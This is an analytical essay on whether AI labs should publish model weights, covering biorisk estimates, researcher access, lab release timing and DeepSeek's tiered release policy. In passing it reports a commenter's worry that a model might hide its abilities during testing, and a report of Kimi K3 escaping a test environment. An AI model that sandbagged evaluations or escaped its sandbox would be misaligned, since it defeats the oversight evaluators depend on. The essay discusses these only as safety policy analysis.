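On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader calculated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That would be 2.36 million people in 2025, so Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 would add about 4%. The reader didn't know whether this was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that more formal models based on expert surveys existed but weren't yet public.

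In the LessWrong discussion of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, one commenter pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists lowers the risk substantially. But his estimate requires only a few slightly competent attempts, and he thought it was hard to be confident there would be none. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

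The laboratory trial with novices is another reason for doubt, since AI made little difference to how many participants finished the central tasks. That doesn't refute Greenblatt, who was writing about models that do help amateurs significantly. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that a well-prompted version of o3 had reached that level.

Another objection is that safety research may not need the largest open models. A commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the full DeepSeek R1 and V3 models. They mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, including a small distilled version of R1. Developers could therefore publish small models and withhold large ones, and researchers would keep most of the benefit until small models became dangerous too. A developer would also lose fewer customers by filtering biology out of a small model, since most prefer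 the large one. Someone replied that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones, but agreed that further open releases might not matter.

This is a serious objection, and the low use of Kimi in Dunivin's data is consistent with it. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* gives a reason older models could stay useful. If AI systems eventually run most safety experiments, computing power may become scarcer than researchers' time, which would favour experiments on models well below the frontier. Work on training methods and internal mechanisms can probably often start with such models. But some results change with size, as Dombrowski and colleagues found, so researchers would still need a way to check their findings on larger models.

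One commenter worried that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer would publish it by mistake and it could spread beyond anyone's control. Greenblatt's thresholds don't protect against this, because a developer can apply them only to abilities that its tests detect. The commenter also thought some people should object to such releases in advance, so that others would listen to them if something went wrong.

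Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, came to a similar view about campaigning, but for a different reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August 2026, he argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters but react strongly after small ones. He thinks AI would make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it made one a thousand times as effective, and he expects the first minor attack to bring a ban. He therefore argues that safety advocates should save their political influence for AI takeover, which might come without warning. He says most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights.

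Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve so fast, and bioterrorism be so rare, that no small attack comes before a large one. But he thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments. A ban also can't remove the models people have already downloaded, which is another weakness in his argument. If AI is advancing quickly when the warning comes, the best of those models may already be much more dangerous than the one used in the first attack.

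### Access without publication

Greenblatt writes that his case for open weights would be substantially weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. White-box access lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and see all of its internal activity.

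A developer can provide some of the deeper tools through an API without releasing the weights. This still carries risks, since word probabilities can reveal a model's size, and an evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and records of what each user does.

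In practice, access has been much more limited. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That leaves little time to design a new test or repeat a surprising result, and an open-ended research project can take months.

Secure facilities could allow deeper study of the newest models. Researchers might work in a guarded room at the company, or use a secure enclave, protected hardware that lets them run an analysis without seeing the company's secrets. Enclaves are still inefficient for very large computations and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

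*Position* (2025) proposes a different substitute. Any lab that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a much smaller "analog" model, distilled from the large one and trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers could study the small model freely, but they would have to confirm that their results also held for the large one.

Delayed release would eventually give researchers the actual weights. The wait would matter most to those studying new behaviour and least to those who already use older models. A developer could also publish a closed model's weights when it retires the model, so that others could repeat earlier experiments. But a short delay would do little to reduce biological threats, because defences against them take a long time to build.

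| Substitute | What researchers can still do | What they lose | Who decides which researchers take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged API access | Retrain the newest models and study their internals, within limits | Freedom to change anything, and a version that is sure to last | The developer |
| Secure facility | Examine the newest models in depth | Speed and convenience | The developer, or a public body if it runs the facility |
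| Small analog model | Study and retrain it without restriction | Certainty that results apply to the full model | Nobody |
| Delayed release | Study and retrain the actual model | Early access | Nobody, once the weights are public |

A developer that chooses which researchers get access has considerable power, because it could turn away its critics. It might also turn researchers away for ordinary reasons, such as having too few staff to supervise them. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Even a generous reading might not cover a doctoral student with a new idea, who isn't evaluating a model for anyone.

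An independent panel could instead choose which researchers the developer gives access to, judging applicants on their plans and security. The panel would also have to admit other teams to check published results, and the developer would have to keep the same version of the model running until those teams had finished.

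## Whether one lab's decision changes which open models exist and get used

All the harms and benefits described so far depend on a lab's decision changing what people can download. A rival can cancel most of that change by publishing a comparable model soon afterward.

A release decision can affect whether a capability ever becomes openly available, how soon it does, and whose model people use for it. Someone who fears biological attacks cares about whether and when the capability becomes available, because an attacker can use any lab's weights. A government worried about relying on Chinese companies cares mainly about whose model its businesses choose. People easily confuse these effects because most of the evidence is download counts, which mainly show whose model is popular.

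### What one lab's restraint is worth

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, several labs are working towards a model with the same new capability, and each would publish the weights. Each lab's time to finish follows an exponential distribution with an average of 12 months, so a lab that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has been working. The labs don't influence one another.

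The probability that one lab has published nothing after $t$ months is $e^{-t/12}$. For the capability to be unavailable at that point, all $n$ labs must still be waiting, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{no release by month } t) = \left(e^{-t/12}\right)^n = e^{-nt/12}$$

This is another exponential distribution, with an average of $12/n$ months.

| Labs willing to publish | Average wait for the first open model | Delay added by the latest lab to abstain |
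|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | |
| 5 | 2.4 months | 0.4 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 2 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 0 | No open model | No limit |

The first lab to abstain delays the capability's open release by about 12 days. The fifth delays it by six months, although it gives up no more than the first did. The capability stays closed only if the sixth lab also abstains. A lab therefore has little reason to hold back alone, but much more reason to if it expects the others to do the same.

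The table describes labs that choose a policy before anyone knows who will finish first. A lab with a finished model has more influence, because withholding that model makes the public wait an average of 2.4 months for one of the other five labs to release weights.

Labs also differ in speed. If lab $i$ has an average wait of $\mu_i$ months, the first model arrives after an average of

$$\frac{1}{1/\mu_1 + 1/\mu_2 + \dots + 1/\mu_n}$$

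months. With one lab averaging 2 months and five averaging 24, the first open model takes 1.4 months. Without the fast lab it takes 4.8. A leading lab can therefore buy several months on its own, while a slow one buys almost nothing.

### Imitation, distillation and shared causes

Labs watch one another closely. Baidu's chief executive had argued for keeping models closed, but the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, an account of a Stanford analysis, attributes the reversal to pressure from successful open models. If one lab's release draws in another lab, it also adds a competitor to the race for the next capability.

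Restraint could spread in the same way. If one of the six labs abstains and persuades three others to join it, the average wait rises from 2 months to 6. But a lab that abstains may leave a gap in the market that another company is tempted to fill. Amazon said it was tempted to release Ergo because there was no reputable American open-weight model.

Distillation weakens the effect of withholding weights, because if a lab still sells access to its model, other labs can train on the outputs. Suppose the other five labs do this and cut their average wait from 12 months to 8. The first open model then arrives after 1.6 months, sooner than if all six labs had worked separately and been willing to publish. Withholding the weights still delays the capability compared with publishing them at once, but by less than the 2.4 months in the simple case.

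Labs also depend on many of the same inputs, such as new chips and published research. Restraint by only some labs achieves less when their progress is more closely linked. In the extreme case, all six would finish on the same day, and five could abstain without delaying the capability because the sixth would publish that day.

### GPT-2 and the first copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI initially released only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released a larger version in May, another in August, and the full model in November.

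Others had started copying it by then. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made his own version but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI. In August, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size model that they said cost about $50,000 in computing. By withholding their models, OpenAI and Leahy therefore kept models of this kind closed for about six months.

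Copying GPT-2 would probably have taken longer without OpenAI's paper and smaller models, which showed people what to build. OpenAI's announcement that the full model was too risky to publish may also have made copying it more attractive.

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. The delay may have helped by giving people time to prepare, but no obvious wave of abuse followed the full release either. GPT-2 probably wasn't capable enough to do much harm, so the episode is better evidence of how long a lab will hold back a model than of whether holding it back protects anyone.

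### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It kept the weights private, filtered requests and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. In August, Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model. OpenAI's decision to keep its weights private had delayed open access to this kind of image generation by less than five months. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September and credited better safety systems, though by then it also had a free competitor.

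Stability AI's decision to publish probably mattered much more. The other leading image generators, from Google and Midjourney, were closed, so few labs could have released a substitute soon. Within about a year of the release, models of the same technical type as Stable Diffusion went from under 1% of Hugging Face downloads to 20%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%, as many hobbyists and online groups began adapting the model to particular artistic styles.

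Someone else would presumably have published such a model eventually. Researchers in Munich had described the method in December 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and Stability AI's chief executive said the computing cost about $600,000. But the modified image generators that people now use to make abuse imagery came out of this early, very active community. If the first good open model had been released a year later, with abusive images removed from its training data and a better way of detecting its output, some of that harm might not have happened.

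### Llama as a starting point for Chinese labs

Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model in February 2023, and someone leaked them online within about a week. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its Yi model that year but trained its own weights. DeepSeek later used Llama's weights, training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from its own R1 model. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 4.6 million downloads of that Llama-based model.

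These cases show that Chinese labs benefited from Meta's releases, but not that they depended on them. Reusing Llama's design saved a lab some experiments, but Meta had described the design in a paper, so withholding only the weights wouldn't have hidden it. A lab that wanted ready-made weights could soon have used Mistral's. By Lambert and Brand's count, 57% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in December 2023 were built on Mistral's models. DeepSeek also made a version of R1 from a smaller Qwen model, and people downloaded it five times as often as the Llama version. Meta probably saved Chinese developers some months in 2023, but its releases became less important to them as Alibaba's models improved.

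华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that most American open-weight models with over 100 billion parameters released from January to July 2026 were based on Chinese models. Many of these were only compressed copies or versions adapted to particular chips, so they added little new capability. American companies trained a few large models themselves, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. If Chinese labs had stopped publishing, American companies would have had far fewer large open models to offer.

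### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's return

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an online Q&A that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had continued to release weights for other kinds of models, such as speech recognition models.

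The timing suggests that R1 influenced OpenAI, but there were other pressures to release an open-weight model. The US government endorsed such models in July 2025, shortly before OpenAI's release. Altman said that not everyone at the company agreed on the need for a new approach to open source, and that it wasn't the company's top priority. OpenAI might well have released an open-weight model without R1, but probably later.

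R1 quickly attracted users too. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text that OpenRouter processed with open models in January 2025. By June, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 handled 75.6%. By August, Meta's recorded share was zero, though it may have kept a little, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month. Some of this change came from developers' disappointment with Llama 4, which Meta released in April.

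The gpt-oss models had almost no effect on which capabilities were openly available, since a Qwen3 model with a higher general capability score was already public. But they changed which models people used. By May 2026 the larger one had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model with 100 to 250 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand also found that six months after release, it had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model in that size range had at the same age.

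OpenAI's reputation probably explains part of this success. It also helped that the model can run on a single high-end chip and had few strong competitors of its size. Even so, gpt-oss didn't reverse the wider trend toward Chinese language models, whose lead over American ones in cumulative downloads grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million by March 2026. These totals don't measure how many gpt-oss users would otherwise have chosen a Chinese model.

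### Meta's change of course

Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open weights, but in April 2026 it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August it published the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under a licence with few restrictions. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and takes up less than 20 gigabytes when compressed, so people can run it on their own machines.

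Safety may be one reason Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced. But Meta had also spent heavily on a new AI team after Llama 4's poor reception and needed a return on that money. Because this commercial pressure may also explain the decision, it isn't clear evidence that a safety norm works.

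The decision had little visible effect on users, because many had already left. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten eight months before Muse Spark came out. Those who had built on older Llama models could also keep using them. Meta's models still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, even though Meta had released little for almost a year.

If Meta had published Muse Spark, American companies would have had a stronger domestic model to build on, and some would probably have used it instead of a Chinese one. That is the clearest drawback of Meta's decision. The effect on overall availability was smaller, because Chinese labs were already publishing most of the leading open models.

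Competition is the usual explanation for Muse Glimmer's release. 华尔街见闻 describes it as a response to Chinese developers, and Nvidia released a model of similar size the next day. People already had several good models of about that size, including the smaller gpt-oss and versions of Qwen, so Muse Glimmer, too, mostly affected which developer's model they chose.

### Kimi K3 and the next model along

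Kimi K3 became the largest open-weight model, with about 2.8 trillion parameters, when Moonshot published its weights in late July 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai had released open-weight models with up to 1.65 trillion. But a larger model isn't necessarily more capable, and a rival soon caught up in at least one field. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. Barry later ranked it the best open model for cyber skills.

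If Moonshot had withheld K3, an equally capable open model for cyber work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, would probably still have appeared within about three weeks. That was too little time for Z.ai to have trained GLM-5.3 in response to K3. K3's release could have influenced Z.ai's decision to publish the weights, but Z.ai had already published the weights of earlier GLM models. An open model that matched K3 at other skills, such as scientific work, might have taken longer to appear.

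Anthropic's suspension of Fable in June made some customers look for a model that nobody could withdraw, which may also have increased interest in K3. The suspension can't explain why K3 exists, since Moonshot must have started work on such a large model well before then.

### How quickly users switch

Customers who rent models can switch within weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it handled 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model text, according to Lambert and Brand. DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1% by then. Developers using such a service can often change models by editing a line of code, so they lose very little if one lab stops publishing.

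People who modify models switch more slowly, because they have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing. They also prefer a model that many others use. *Alibaba’s AI models reach 3 billion downloads, outpacing Meta and Google*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, explains that Qwen benefits because developers build more versions of a popular model, and those versions attract more developers. An early release can therefore influence for years whose model people use, even if rivals soon match its abilities.

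Licence terms also affect which models get used. According to the Hugging Face survey described by 华尔街见闻, 81% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 had one of two standard licences that let people modify, share and sell them. Only 29% of comparable American models did. Meta, Google or OpenAI could win back some users by adopting more permissive licences, without releasing more capable models.

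In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that companies were looking beyond American suppliers as Chinese models improved. Companies that switch because the models are cheap and good enough would probably turn to another Chinese lab first if one withheld its models.

### Downloads and derivatives by country

China leads the United States in every recent count of open-model use, but the size of the lead depends on the method. Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. They included only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of these downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers accounted for 15.8%. More than half of the downloads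 were of models from unaffiliated users and online groups, many of whom repackage other developers' models.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* draws on the same project but reports a much larger lead for China, with 44.2% of downloads to the United States' 27.9%. China's share amounts to 2.7 billion downloads, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for all countries over five years, so The Decoder's figures probably include repeated downloads that Longpre and colleagues removed.

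Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 language models and counted every request for a model's files. In their data, China overtook the United States in late July 2025. OpenRouter's figures measure use rather than downloads, but Longpre and colleagues warn that its users aren't typical and that its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to access elsewhere. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports one week of OpenRouter's figures.

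| Source | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of new models, August 2024 to August 2025, without repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Downloads of new models in 2025, probably with repeats | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Lambert and Brand | All downloads of leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Global Times | Tokens processed through OpenRouter, 3 to 9 August 2026 | 34.25 trillion | 9.17 trillion |

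Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, gives another figure, 41% of Hugging Face downloads for Chinese models.

Counts of derivatives show a larger shift. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The Stanford analysis put the figure at 63% in September 2025. Almost all of the February share came from one company, whose Qwen models accounted for 69% of new derivatives.

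Alibaba reports higher numbers for Qwen than Hugging Face does. Fortune (2026), citing a company statement, reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months and over 300,000 derivatives. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade body CCPIT, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. Hugging Face's summer survey counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Adevărul's *China câștigă teren în cursa AI* adds 329 million for OpenAI. According to Constellation Research, the survey also counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about half of Alibaba's figure.

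A claim that people downloaded Chinese models 328 million times in August 2026 is harder to trace. The ATOM Report and Hugging Face's summer survey both appeared before the month ended, so neither can be the source. The number is plausible, since the survey's total for Qwen alone averages about 292 million a month. But without a stated method, nobody can compare the August figure with the other counts.

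These totals are poor measures of the use of frontier models. In the summer survey, models with more than 100 billion parameters accounted for 1% of downloads of models whose size was known, and no model released in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded. The survey's data ended a few days after Kimi K3 came out. A company can also serve a million customers from one download, and a criminal may never need a second copy. A small share of downloads is therefore no evidence that a release adds little risk.

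### How many labs would have to hold back

The waiting-time illustration depends mainly on how many labs could publish a comparable model. That number is large for fairly capable models. The Stanford analysis lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish high-performing weights, in addition to Mistral and the American developers. If one of them stopped publishing, most users would hardly notice.

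Fewer labs compete at the top. When the Stanford researchers looked at Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open-weight model. The American labs could all have stopped releasing open models then without lowering the best open-weight score. In the illustration, with five equally fast labs, one Chinese lab's abstaining would have added only 0.6 months.

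If all the Chinese labs had stopped, the effect would have been larger but still limited. In Raschka's December 2026 figures, Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days. If Ergo was the best alternative, open-weight models would have fallen that much further behind the frontier. The delay could have been longer, because so many large American models start from Chinese weights, or shorter, because the absence of Chinese competitors would have given Meta, OpenAI and Google a stronger reason to publish better models.

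## Release rules that developers set for themselves

A lab has more reason to hold back a dangerous model if it expects its rivals to do the same, and a published rule can help create that expectation. DeepSeek published one on the transparency pages of its website on 3 December 2026. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes it as a summary of the company's policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of widespread harm from capabilities with both good and bad uses. DeepSeek hasn't abandoned open weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company explained only how it will decide which models to keep closed and didn't name any.

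### What DeepSeek tests before a release

DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale through persuasion or deception (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

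Recent events gave DeepSeek reason to worry about at least two of these. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Ding and Anderson also report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

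DeepSeek holds that risk depends on a model's abilities, its tendencies, the resources it can use and where it runs. It distinguishes between a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to and one that does tend to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model but is less reassuring for published weights, because someone who downloads them can train the model to deceive.

DeepSeek approves a model for its website and API separately from approving the release of its weights, so it could sell access to a model for years without letting anyone download it. Before it publishes the weights, it has to test the model in all four areas without the filters its own service adds.

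DeepSeek has relied on those filters in the past. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate for its model up to three times higher than those of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem, but people who download the weights don't get that system.

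Testing a model without its service filters is still a weaker test than the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. Liu and ITHome describe DeepSeek's tests without these filters, but neither mentions fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. If DeepSeek skips that step, its tests will measure how the model behaves as released but may miss how it could behave after someone fine-tunes it.

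### The three levels

DeepSeek compares each new model with the best open-weight model and with the frontier model, meaning the best model that any developer offers through a controlled service. The level in each risk area depends on the new model's score $s$, the best open-weight model's score $b$ and the frontier model's score $f$.

| Level | Score | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
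|---|---|---|
| L1 | $s < b$ | Safety tests, including the ones without service filters |
| L2 | $b \le s < f$ | The same tests, an analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | $s \ge f$ | The red-line analysis, committee approval, and a written internal record of a sufficient safety margin |

A red line marks a risk that the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek sets the level for each area separately (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so one model could be L1 in biology and L3 in cybersecurity. According to Inc. Russia, the strictest conditions apply if a model reaches the frontier in even one area. This is sensible because a model that trails in the general rankings may still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

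Reports differ on how firmly the L3 condition binds DeepSeek. TechNode and ITHome both report that DeepSeek can't publish the weights without the safety margin. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes a softer version, in which DeepSeek "may" stop the release unless its analysis documents a margin. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a margin, it could delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities.

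Nobody outside the company can say how large the margin has to be either. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that has only just begun. That is honest, since nobody has a good way to measure how close a model is to helping with a pandemic weapon. But it gives DeepSeek's staff wide discretion to decide that a margin is sufficient.

A new ethics committee makes the decision for L2 and L3 weights. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It may invite outside experts when necessary. The mix should stop the people who built a model from approving it alone, but several members will also be responsible for product launches and budgets.

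### How a rival's release lowers the level

Suppose that on some test of cyber skill the best open-weight model scores 90 and the frontier model 100 (these numbers are invented). DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 93, which makes it L2. Before the committee meets, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 95. DeepSeek's unchanged model now scores below the best open-weight model, so it becomes L1, and DeepSeek no longer has to check it against the red lines or ask the committee.

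This is reasonable for DeepSeek alone, because an attacker can already download the better model. But because the baseline moves, many small steps can add up to a large risk.

If five labs adopt the same levels, the best open-weight score can rise only when one of them publishes an L2 or L3 model, so somebody examines each new level of capability before it becomes open to everyone. This is the best feature of the scheme. The labs do the most work on the releases that add the most capability, and a lab that is well behind can publish without much trouble.

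But each lab applies its own red lines, and only one has to approve. Say that a model scoring 95 really is too dangerous, that all five labs can build one, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

If each lab is right nine times out of ten, at least one would still release the dangerous model about 41% of the time. Any lab that had refused to publish a slightly weaker model could then reclassify that model as L1. A shared norm of this kind is therefore about as strict as the least careful lab near the frontier, whether or not that lab has adopted it.

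Closed labs can move the upper boundary in the same way. An open-weight model that scores 102 is L3 while the frontier is at 100. If a closed lab then launches a model that scores 106, the open-weight model drops to L2, and its developer no longer has to document a safety margin. The public isn't any better protected against the open weights, and the new closed model sits behind filters and account checks. A developer could avoid the documentation requirement by waiting for such a launch.

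How many open-weight models reach L3 also depends on which closed models DeepSeek counts as the frontier. In cybersecurity, fewer will reach it if the frontier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, than if it includes only models that anyone can use.

In Moonshot's published results on its cyber test, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% with its safety measures and 90.5% without them, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7%. If V4.1 Flash was the best open-weight model on that test, DeepSeek's levels would put the restricted Kimi at L1 and the unrestricted one at L2 or higher. A lab in Moonshot's position would then have a practical reason to restrict its model, because it could skip the committee. That reason would disappear once anyone released an open-weight model that scored 91%.

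These gaps are also small compared with the margins of error on measures such as Epoch AI's index, so a lab often couldn't tell whether its model was above or below the best rival. It could then choose whichever test gave the more convenient answer. A lab could avoid much of this problem by setting a score above which it always does the red-line analysis, whatever other labs have published.

### What other developers have done

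Moonshot's stated aim is narrower than DeepSeek's policy, covering only one of its four areas. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company said it doesn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, this limit starts roughly where L3 does. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. K3.1 Pro still did better on the cyber test than its predecessor, though nobody outside the company had verified the scores when Moonshot announced them.

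Tencent made similar choices for Hy4, the model it launched on 4 November. It kept training material on finding and fixing software flaws but filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Defenders use these techniques too, so the filtering probably also makes Hy4 less useful to customers. The company's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher hacking risk and concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

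Tencent offered Hy4 before publishing its weights. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that the company promised to release the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests. Outsiders would then see the test results when the weights come out, too late to object before the release.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba also reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and improved their defensive ones. It kept the weights of its flagship Qwen model private but released those of a smaller Qwen4 model in early December. Withholding the flagship's weights is consistent with a safety rule, but a company can also do this because it wants to sell access to its best model.

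Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3 in August and used the time before release to help defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, it first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the weights came out. These steps gave defenders a head start, which they need when fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it.

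In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely delayed the release of its own open-weight model, and Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests. The announcement came the day after Moonshot released Kimi K2, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI was therefore willing to wait while a competitor got the attention, although it released gpt-oss within a month.

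Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework is now in its second version. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped.

The restrictions at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all became public after China proposed an export ban on some AI hacking tools in October, so fear of the law may explain some of them. It can't easily explain Moonshot's, because the company announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal, which is too little time to choose training data and retrain a model of nearly three trillion parameters. Moonshot may have known that a proposal was coming, though.

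Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Cost matters when a rule is voluntary, because a developer is more likely to filter some documents than to give up a release. The labs' behaviour so far is consistent with this.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

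*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, proposes a procedure that labs could share. It mainly adds a reason to treat open-weight models more strictly than closed models with the same abilities. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first three factors, because anyone can run the model anywhere and change it. A capability that would be acceptable behind an API may therefore be too dangerous to publish.

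They distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people who use ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with as much money and computing power as a developer. The weakest users can download models that the strongest have modified, so a developer can't dismiss a difficult attack just because few people could carry it out.

Their testing requirements go further than those Liu and ITHome report for DeepSeek. To test its model, a developer should fine-tune it maliciously, edit its weights and tamper with it in other ways. Auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal states. The developer should also repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the training data, the post-training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. The results put the model in one of three zones.

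| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified | Publish the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with added measures | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

A rival's release can move a model from L2 to L1 more directly than it can move one from red to green. But Tse and colleagues also consider other models when deciding how much evaluation a release needs, recommending the most intensive evaluation for releases that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below. To limit gradual drift, they want developers to review periodically whether a series of acceptable releases has changed the total risk.

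Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than selling access does. They say they will add it if the evidence changes. DeepSeek includes it, which seems the safer choice, since a developer can at least shut down a model that misbehaves on its own servers but can't shut down copies that others run.

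The framework doesn't quantify these principles. Developers weigh the four considerations together, and Tse and colleagues accept that different developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Two careful labs could therefore put it in different zones, and the more permissive one would decide what the public can download. The framework also isn't binding. Z.ai helped write it, and it uses the staged release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as a practical example.

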